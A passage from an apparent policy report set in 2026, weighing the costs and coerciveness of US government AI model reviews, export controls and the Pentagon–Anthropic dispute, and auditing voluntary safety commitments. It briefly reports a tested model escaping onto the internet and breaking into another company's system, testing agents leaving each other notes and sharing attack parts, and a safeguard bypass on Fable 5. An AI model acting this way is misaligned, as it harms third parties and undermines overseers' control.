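Sharing information about distillation would be the easiest part to test. Two developers could swap lists of suspicious accounts and count how many each had missed. If other companies joined in different months, researchers could also check whether distillers got less data from each company after it joined. Anthropic already counts suspicious exchanges by laboratory, so it could supply figures from before the sharing began.

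## What does cooperation cost in speed and competition?

A developer that lets officials examine a model before release may have to launch it later, which gives rivals time to catch up. Smaller companies complain that they don't know the rules for these reviews, while the largest developers do. American developers could also lose customers abroad if cooperation makes foreign buyers fear that Washington will decide which models they get and when.

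### What a 30-day hold does to a lead

Suppose an American developer finishes a model G months before a Chinese rival finishes an equally good one, and the rival releases its model at once. If the American developer holds its model back for 30 days while officials test it, its lead in public products shrinks to about G − 1 months. Its lead in development is still G months, as long as its staff keep training the next model and using the unreleased one in their own work.

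This loss doesn't grow with each release. If the developer holds every model for 30 days, every model reaches the public about a month late, so the public lead stays at G − 1. If the American lead is three to eight months, the hold removes between a third and an eighth of it. The 90-day review in the earlier draft of Trump's order could have eliminated a three-month lead.

A hold slows the developer more if other work has to stop during it. A waiting period can block release to customers, use inside the company, or the training of later versions, as annawang (2026) notes in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. The table starts from a four-month lead and shows how many months of it remain by the developer's second submitted model, because some of the delay appears only then.

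| What happens during each hold | Lead in public products | Lead in development |
|---|---|---|
| There is no hold | 4 | 4 |
| Release waits, and all other work continues | 3 | 4 |
| Release waits, and then only trusted partners have the model for two months | 1 | 4 |
| Staff can't use the held model, which slows research by a fifth | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Training of the next model stops | 2 | 3 |
| Release waits, and the rival loses ten days because it can't distil the model yet | 3.3 | 4.3 |

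Stopping training sets a developer back so much because the delays add up. A developer that stopped for a month after each model would lose its development lead after four pauses. A long partner stage doesn't reduce that lead, but it can take away most of the commercial benefit of being first.

It is unclear which row describes the American framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that during the 30 days "employees would be limited from accessing models", which would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, but it doesn't specify whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, a Fortune newsletter, takes it to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the hold slows research as well as sales. If the rule is about government employees, it is an ordinary security precaution and places no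 burden on the developer.

Losing the use of a new model matters more as AI does more of the research. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) uses a simulation from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, to study a rule that makes developers wait before using a new model to help build the next one. In the simulation, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The delay is longer than the wait because the wait happens again with each new model, but it is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A 30-day wait would cause a delay between these two, perhaps around two months, though all these figures depend on a speculative account of how AI will speed up its own development.

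The delay to a launch can also be much shorter than 30 days. A developer that would have spent three weeks on its own final checks is delayed by only nine days if officials test the model at the same time. Axios reports that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Submitting later makes the results more reliable, since the model changes less afterwards, but it leaves less time for the two sets of tests to overlap.

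Waiting for the rules also caused a delay. According to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI held back its latest models while the administration finished the framework. Officials could avoid this delay by settling the rules before they ask developers to follow them.

A hold may slow Chinese developers too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that if American companies slowed their development, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. A hold on release has only the first effect, since spies can still try to steal the held model. The last row of the table therefore shows a slightly larger lead in development. The ten days are a guess, and nobody outside the Chinese companies is likely to know the true figure.

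### Anthropic's six-week delay

Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic decided in November 2026 to postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data.) Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wanted time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to other work, including alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

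He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A company two months ahead of its nearest competitor would lose about three quarters of its lead if it released its next model six weeks late.

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland suspects that this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods during the delay, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they have learnt.

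Amodei and Lifland could both be right, since a model can arrive weeks late and still be better than it would have been. But outsiders can't tell how much of the six weeks was a sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time refining them anyway.

Lifland expects a larger effect from another Anthropic decision, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research more capable ones. If Anthropic kept to this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, he estimates that it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. In his simulation, a short wait for every model has more effect than a single delay three times as long.

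Anthropic delayed the start of training, so no customer lost access to anything and the more dangerous model didn't exist yet. The government's hold comes after training, when a spy could steal the model. The hold is meant to give officials and defenders time with a finished model, which delaying training doesn't do. Anthropic also imposed its delay on itself, so the delay isn't a cost of cooperating with the government.

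It is still some evidence that a leading developer can tolerate a delay of a few weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly because Amodei announced several other things in the same essay, but investors evidently didn't panic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that America is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

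Some people in the industry want more delay. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable but wants the industry to slow down. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. For people who share his view, the problem with a 30-day hold is that development continues during it.

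### Does cooperation favour the largest companies?

On 4 August 2026, White House staff explained the new framework to a small group of companies that, according to Nolan, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Smaller and open-source developers were largely absent, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

Companies that attended the meeting learned details that matter for planning a launch. Axios' sources say the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art capabilities" and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Attendees could ask an official what the terms meant, while other companies have to guess from news reports. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes a worry that these companies won't volunteer for review because they know too little about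 it. They would then also miss government testers' free search for flaws.

More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked Trump in September to publish the framework, but two months later the administration was still refusing. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), praises the administration's efforts on AI but insists that the framework "must be public". *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) quotes the letter's claim that the government has "a fundamental responsibility to share the parameters" of its reviews.

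The choice of trusted partners could give insiders a larger advantage than the secret rules do. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, a June legal essay in Just Security, points out that the order neither defines trusted partners nor limits the partner stage, so developers and officials could restrict a powerful model to partners they chose for as long as they liked. The essay calls this control of a "chokepoint", a place in a network that others have to pass through, and argues that the administration uses chokepoints to reward allies and punish enemies. It cites the law firm A&O Shearman, which advised companies to approach agencies "proactively" if they wanted to become trusted partners.

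Even companies that don't build AI may lose out this way. Suppose two firms sell security software, but only one gets a model that is excellent at finding flaws. After two months, that firm can show customers hundreds of flaws that its competitor missed, even if its engineers are no better.

Events since June partly support this fear. OpenAI did limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, but its plan for a wider release of Astra suggests that developers don't want to restrict their best products to a small group for long, because they have too much to gain from ordinary customers. The essay also admits that the order may have no effect.

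Open-weight developers have mixed feelings about the framework because it exempts them. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported the exemption the day after the meeting. Nolan found that some developers were unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily. They fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Others told her that the exemption could help companies trying to catch up, since they face fewer obstacles.

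A developer in a hurry clearly benefits from avoiding a 30-day hold. The harm from lacking official approval is harder to show. Nolan reports fears about it but no lost contracts. The harm would become much clearer if federal agencies started buying only models that had passed the review.

The exemption also creates an odd incentive, because a developer can avoid the review by choosing an open-weight release, which nobody can reverse. Few companies would give away their best model to save a month, but a company already considering an open release now has another reason to choose it. The review doesn't cover Chinese open-weight models either. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them.

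Defenders of the framework can reply that it burdens only the companies best able to bear it. Ramkumar's sources expected it to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google most, and thought that even Meta and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, might not have to take part. Under the framework as reported, a typical startup has nothing to submit, which answers the usual complaint about the cost of compliance. Lyons (2026) made that complaint in May in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, arguing that large companies can absorb the cost of government approval much more easily than startups, but he was writing about a mandatory system, before Trump signed the order.

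Whether this remains true depends on the threshold. If it stays fixed while AI improves, small developers will soon cross it, because cheap models reach today's best results within months. If it moves with the best models, as the phrase "state-of-the-art" implies, it will keep covering only a few companies. Either way, the reply addresses only the burdens of cooperation, not the benefits, which go to the same few companies. Publishing everything except the classified benchmarks would remove much of those companies' advantage with little harm to security.

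### Will foreign customers look elsewhere?

Foreign governments know as little about the framework as small American developers do. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that allies outside the process will be "left guessing" how it works. Axios' sources could not tell whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. A hospital in Denmark might therefore wait weeks or months longer than one in Ohio for a model that finds flaws in its systems, though criminals can attack both.

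That is a good reason to want another supplier, but switching is much harder. A minister can call for independence from American technology without spending anything, while a backup contract costs some money and moving all of an organisation's work costs a great deal. Some organisations do move. In 2025 the International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package, after American sanctions on its prosecutor had raised fears about access. However, a month's wait for a new model is a far milder threat than sanctions.

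Switching between AI models can be easier than replacing office software, because a programmer can often send the same requests to a different company's model. However, the customer may have to accept a weaker model. The strongest protection against interference from Washington is an open-weight model on the customer's own computers, since nobody can take it back. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so it is useful that the American exemption for open models lets companies such as Nvidia offer foreign customers the same protection.

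Sales figures for Chinese developers are weak evidence of distrust in American suppliers. Z.ai's rapid growth, for example, began long before Trump signed the order, and low prices explain it better. Foreign customers leaving American suppliers after June 2026 and paying as much or more elsewhere would be convincing evidence.

The sudden withdrawal of a model is a bigger risk to foreign customers than a late launch. A bank in Brazil can keep using its current model if a new one arrives a month late, but some of its work stops if the model it relies on disappears, as two of Anthropic's did for 18 days in June. An orderly review could therefore reassure customers if it made interventions that cause such withdrawals rarer.

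An example with invented numbers shows when a hold would be worth its cost to a developer. Suppose a new model would raise monthly revenue by 10%, so holding it for a month costs a tenth of a month's revenue. Suppose an 18-day suspension would affect models that bring in half of the revenue, which would cost three tenths of a month's revenue. The hold then pays for itself only if it cuts the chance of a suspension by more than 33 percentage points, which is a lot to expect. But if 5% of customers also left for a year after a suspension, the total loss would be nine tenths of a month's revenue, and a cut of just over 11 points would be enough. The case for cooperation therefore depends heavily on how many customers a suspension would drive away.

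Executives seem to think cooperation is worth these drawbacks. They told The Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone later raised safety concerns about the model. An accident with an unreviewed model could lead to lawsuits, lost customers and an angry government.

However, holding a model back from the public for review can't prevent accidents during testing. In the summer of 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a hacking test because an outside contractor, Irregular, had set up the test wrongly. The model then broke into another company's system and made changes there. OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face also happened during testing. The events behind it began in May, when agents testing an unreleased model left notes for one another and shared parts of attacks.

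## Is cooperation voluntary when the government can punish refusal?

A developer that refuses to cooperate avoids the burdens of cooperation but can face worse consequences for refusing. In early 2026 the Trump administration declared Anthropic a security risk after the company rejected the Pentagon's contract terms. In June the administration forced two of Anthropic's models off the market after the company reportedly declined to withdraw one of them. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to limit a release, and it agreed.

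### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military could use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the military used Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of Anthropic's lawsuits.

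In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws do not address. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would ever have a veto over his department.

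On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a term Congress created for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal label on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, said in an email to Amodei about the latest contract wording, "I think we are very close here."

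Like any customer, the government may stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes, but the supply chain risk label gives it more power. Under two laws, from 2010 and 2018, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, including as a subcontractor. Hegseth used both. Lin found that the 2010 law doesn't let Hegseth forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work, and the government's lawyers had already retreated from claiming that it did. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a post by the law firm Wiley, they told the court that contractors could use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system.

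By then Hegseth's announcement had frightened Anthropic's customers, and more than 100 businesses had contacted the company about it. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026, at least ten times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement. A company that rejects a customer's terms expects to lose the contract, but most of this loss would have come from the punishment. Anthropic had a reason to choose a high figure, since it was asking a court for protection. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), so the measures evidently didn't cripple it, though Lin had blocked most of them by then.

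The ban also interrupted security work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier, sent the company stop-work orders. In April, senior White House officials were talking to Amodei about working together on Mythos.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue twice because the two laws send disputes to different courts. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that the 2018 law gives a company 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington. The challenge to the 2010 law went to Lin's court in San Francisco.

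Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She found that the administration had punished the company for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given the company no chance to respond before acting. Some of her best evidence came from a four-page justification in which the Pentagon complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had also backed away from its main technical argument, that Anthropic might have a back door into a model the military was already using. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI elsewhere.

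The Washington court deferred much more to the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the label, weighing the "financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets AI during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September two of the three judges upheld the label.

The majority disagreed with Anthropic mainly about intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, reports that the majority read verbs such as "manipulate" and "deny" in the 2018 law as requiring no bad motive. The majority focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive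 means. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

Her objection is hard to answer. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and the military had used Claude under them for two years while praising its performance. The best argument for the Pentagon is that a commander can't stop mid-operation to check a supplier's terms. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, makes a similar point about the "operational uncertainty" created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason to choose another supplier for military work, but it doesn't explain why the Department of Veterans Affairs had to stop using Claude.

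On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (summarised in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling too. Unless a higher court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of purchases that the 2018 law covers, but it can't enforce the wider ban.

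### The export-control directive of June 2026

Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad. They also cover "deemed exports". If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its California office, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify some software flaws and show how to exploit one of them.

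On 12 June Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed a letter barring foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it withdrew both models from everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted this result and knew their order would produce it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier case in which the government had used export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

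The administration said it feared that hostile users would get around the safeguards. An official told Axios, as quoted in Transformer, that the model had to stay "locked down" until the government's security agencies had strengthened their defences, perhaps within weeks. Officials had tried persuasion first. One said the administration had failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

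Anthropic objected that the reported weakness was minor. In its tests, less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. It also complained that the government had given it no detailed written justification for its position. Anthropic's tests suggest that the reported technique gave attackers little new, but they can't rule out that someone would have extended it to more dangerous requests. Officials who had just seen the report couldn't rule that out either, so a short pause was defensible. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have acted similarly.

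The way officials imposed the pause is harder to justify. They published no criteria for it, and the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that they acted before the testing process in Trump's June order could have started. They also took Mythos 5 away from partners who were using it to defend their systems, although the report concerned Fable 5's safeguards.

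On 26 June officials let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. They lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. The filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the emergency was probably smaller than officials had feared, though they could hardly have known this on 12 June.

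When Anthropic announced the models' return, it promised to give government testers expanded early access to models that advance abilities important to national security, and to their safeguards. It said it would quickly report serious ways around its safeguards, show agencies its threat reports before publication, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. It would also help write a voluntary standard for the industry. Anthropic doesn't describe these promises as a condition of getting its models back, and some of them extend work it was already doing. But it made them knowing that the government could impose the controls again. It also asked for "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers.

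Anthropic's account mentions no legal challenge to the directive, and suing would have been difficult. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from the law that courts normally use to review agencies. A company is therefore mostly limited to arguing that the department broke the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. Anthropic could have argued that the department exceeded its powers, because customers who use Fable 5 online receive its answers, not the model itself. Years earlier, the department had advised cloud companies that running software for foreign customers was generally not an export.

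### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead it offered a preview to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The Center for American Progress quotes OpenAI as saying it did so "at their request", meaning the government's, and also quotes a post by Sam Altman that began "Bad news". Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) goes further, saying that the administration pressured OpenAI and that the government vetted the partners. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

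No known order compelled OpenAI to wait. It may have shared the government's worries, wanted its goodwill, or feared the treatment Anthropic had received. OpenAI had also benefited from Anthropic's earlier refusal. It announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A developer that refuses the government can lose business to a competitor that agrees, even if officials never punish anyone.

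### Is this licensing?

Critics on the left and right have called the result licensing. On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime." Its main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. The Center for American Progress is more worried that a president could abuse the process by holding back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor, perhaps one in which his family has invested. It offers no evidence that Trump has done this.

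Adam Conner uses the same label in *The Many Open Questions*, an October 2026 article in Lawfare, but he also wrote the Center for American Progress essay, so the article isn't independent support for the label. He also asks whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which would matter a great deal to Britain's testers.

President Trump set up a programme in 2025 to promote exports of American AI. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in his administration, told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that the government's willingness to remove the best models "arbitrarily and abruptly" from all foreign use showed that its decision-makers no longer cared about the strategy behind that programme.

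The disclaimer in Trump's order gives defenders of the administration only a weak argument, because it left export controls untouched. Their better argument is that Anthropic launched Fable 5 without permission, even though, according to an official, the administration had tried to get it to wait. Under a real licensing system, the launch would have been illegal. The framework also reportedly exempts open-weight models, so their developers don't need approval. Outsiders can't tell how many closed models have been released without a hold since August, because the framework is secret and nobody publishes a list.

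Unlike a permit, an emergency power leaves a product on the market until officials find a reason to remove it. The June directive looks like an emergency power, but GPT-5.6 looks more like a permit case because OpenAI delayed its broad launch until officials cleared it.

"De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, but there is too little public evidence to say the same of the whole industry. The phrase also makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it is. Transformer, which accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, calls this "the worst version" of licensing because it is arbitrary and comes after release. Drug companies, by contrast, know what evidence to submit for a new medicine and get reasons if it is rejected.

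### Testing whether cooperation is voluntary

A useful test is to ask whether a company can decline, what declining would cost, and whether it can appeal.

| Arrangement | Can a company decline? | Cost of declining | Can it appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreement with CAISI | Yes | No set penalty; less expert help and goodwill | There is nothing to appeal |
| Review under the June order | Yes, on paper | No set penalty; possible retaliation | The order gives companies no right to sue |
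| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Apparently | Unknown; officials could have tried export controls | There was no known order to challenge |
| Pentagon's "all lawful uses" term | Yes | Loss of the contract; for Anthropic, also the label and the federal ban | Yes, but two courts disagree |
| Export-control directive | No | Fines or prison for breaking export law | On narrow grounds; no known ruling involving a frontier model |
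| Defense Production Act order | Usually not | Fines or prison | No known ruling involving a frontier model |

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies prioritize orders needed for national defence. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic but apparently never did, so nobody knows whether it can force a developer to supply a model without restrictions. The Act's rules generally let suppliers reject an order if the buyer won't accept their usual terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were such terms. Lin thought the threat undermined the Pentagon's case, because using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, not as a danger to it.

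The answers in the table also affect one another. A testing agreement with CAISI easily passes the test on its own, but CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the export controls. A developer that gives CAISI a worrying result can't be sure the department won't use it to justify withdrawing the model. The Brennan Center makes a similar point about the 30-day review, where a developer could apparently go ahead despite the government's concerns but would know a legal and financial backlash might follow. Such fears could make companies less frank with testers and so damage the most useful part of cooperation. A written promise not to use confidential test results as grounds for export controls, except in a defined emergency, would reduce this risk.

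A right of appeal is also of little use if the appeal takes too long. Anthropic got its first injunction against the Pentagon 17 days after suing, which is fast for a court, but the Washington court took 200 days to decide. OpenAI waited 12 days for clearance, and Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days. A company facing such a short interruption will usually lose less by giving officials what they want than by suing, even if it would eventually win.

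## Do AI companies keep their voluntary promises?

Companies facing an export ban usually do what officials want. A public promise carries no such threat, so companies largely decide for themselves whether to keep it. The best evidence on whether they do comes from the commitments they made to the White House in 2023, because researchers have checked each one.

### The audit of the 2023 commitments

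In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the commitments. One indicator is whether a company has a programme for detecting disloyal staff. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. They counted only what companies had published themselves by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and news reports.

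The mean score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. Average scores for each commitment varied just as widely.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
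| Sharing information | 53% |
| Testing before release | 35% |
| Helping with major problems | 35% |
| Encouraging outsiders to report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

The 92% average for labelling is inflated because half of the signatories made no audio or image models but got full marks anyway. Those marks make up an eighth of all the points awarded, and without them the overall mean falls to 50%. The companies that did make such models still averaged 84% on labelling.

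The score for weight security was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The detailed results give 23%, because they credit Palantir with full marks while the summary counts it among the zeros.) A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company might protect its weights well without saying so, since details could help thieves, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Some of the 11 hardly develop models, and Meta was giving away the weights of its main models. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 67%, so a company can evidently disclose something about its security without inviting theft.

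Eight companies scored zero on encouraging outsiders to report flaws. Secrecy is a much less plausible explanation for these zeros than for the 11 zeros on weight security, because the commitment was to offer rewards, and rewards can't attract reports unless outsiders know about them. The eight zeros are therefore better evidence of inaction.

The audit can also be too generous, because a company's published claims might be false and because the researchers gave credit for a good step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its services prevents it from detecting some abuse. The researchers did reject some claims, such as Salesforce's rewards for finding flaws, because the company didn't specify that they covered AI systems.

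The larger gap is that nobody knows what the companies would have done without the promises. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, signing may have changed little. The audit can't test this because it has no scores from before the promises or from companies that never signed.

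An earlier check had similar results. Wang and colleagues report that a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories about their progress after a year. Six replied, and she found more progress on testing and watermarks than on sharing information. The researchers mainly advise that a promise should specify what evidence would show that a company had kept it, and should require the company to publish that evidence. The September 2026 accord doesn't specify such evidence or require companies to publish it.

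### The safety frameworks promised at Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that Britain co-chaired, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a document setting out which risks the company would find intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025)). The law firm Freshfields notes that the thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. This promise was better than most of those from 2023 because it specified a document and a date.

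About a month after the deadline, 12 of the 20 companies had published something, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that studies the dangerous abilities of AI models.

| Had published a framework | Had not |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (draft only) | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

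IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices, but METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks.

In late 2025, months after the deadline, the number of companies without a framework was still eight. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still listed none for Mistral or for Zhipu, now called Z.ai. xAI, which had published only a draft, also missed the new deadline of 10 May 2025 it set itself for the final version, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, but it eventually published one.

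Even so, the Seoul promise probably changed what some companies did. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The other nine companies published theirs afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, dates more than half of all the frameworks to 2025, the year of the deadline. Some of the nine might have published anyway, since new laws were about to require something similar. But the cluster of first-time publications around the deadline is stronger evidence that a voluntary promise had an effect than anything in the White House audit.

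Publishing a framework is only the first part of the promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn partly from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, and many commitments were too vague to check. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, reports that the watchdog group found most of the original 16 companies had failed some part of the promise. Its examples include Meta, which had published a framework. Counting published frameworks, which gives 12 out of 20, is therefore the most favourable way to measure whether companies kept the promise.

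### Promises that companies later weakened

Anthropic published the industry's first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set if-then rules. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have certain safeguards in place before it went further. The company called this a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Readers took that to mean Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

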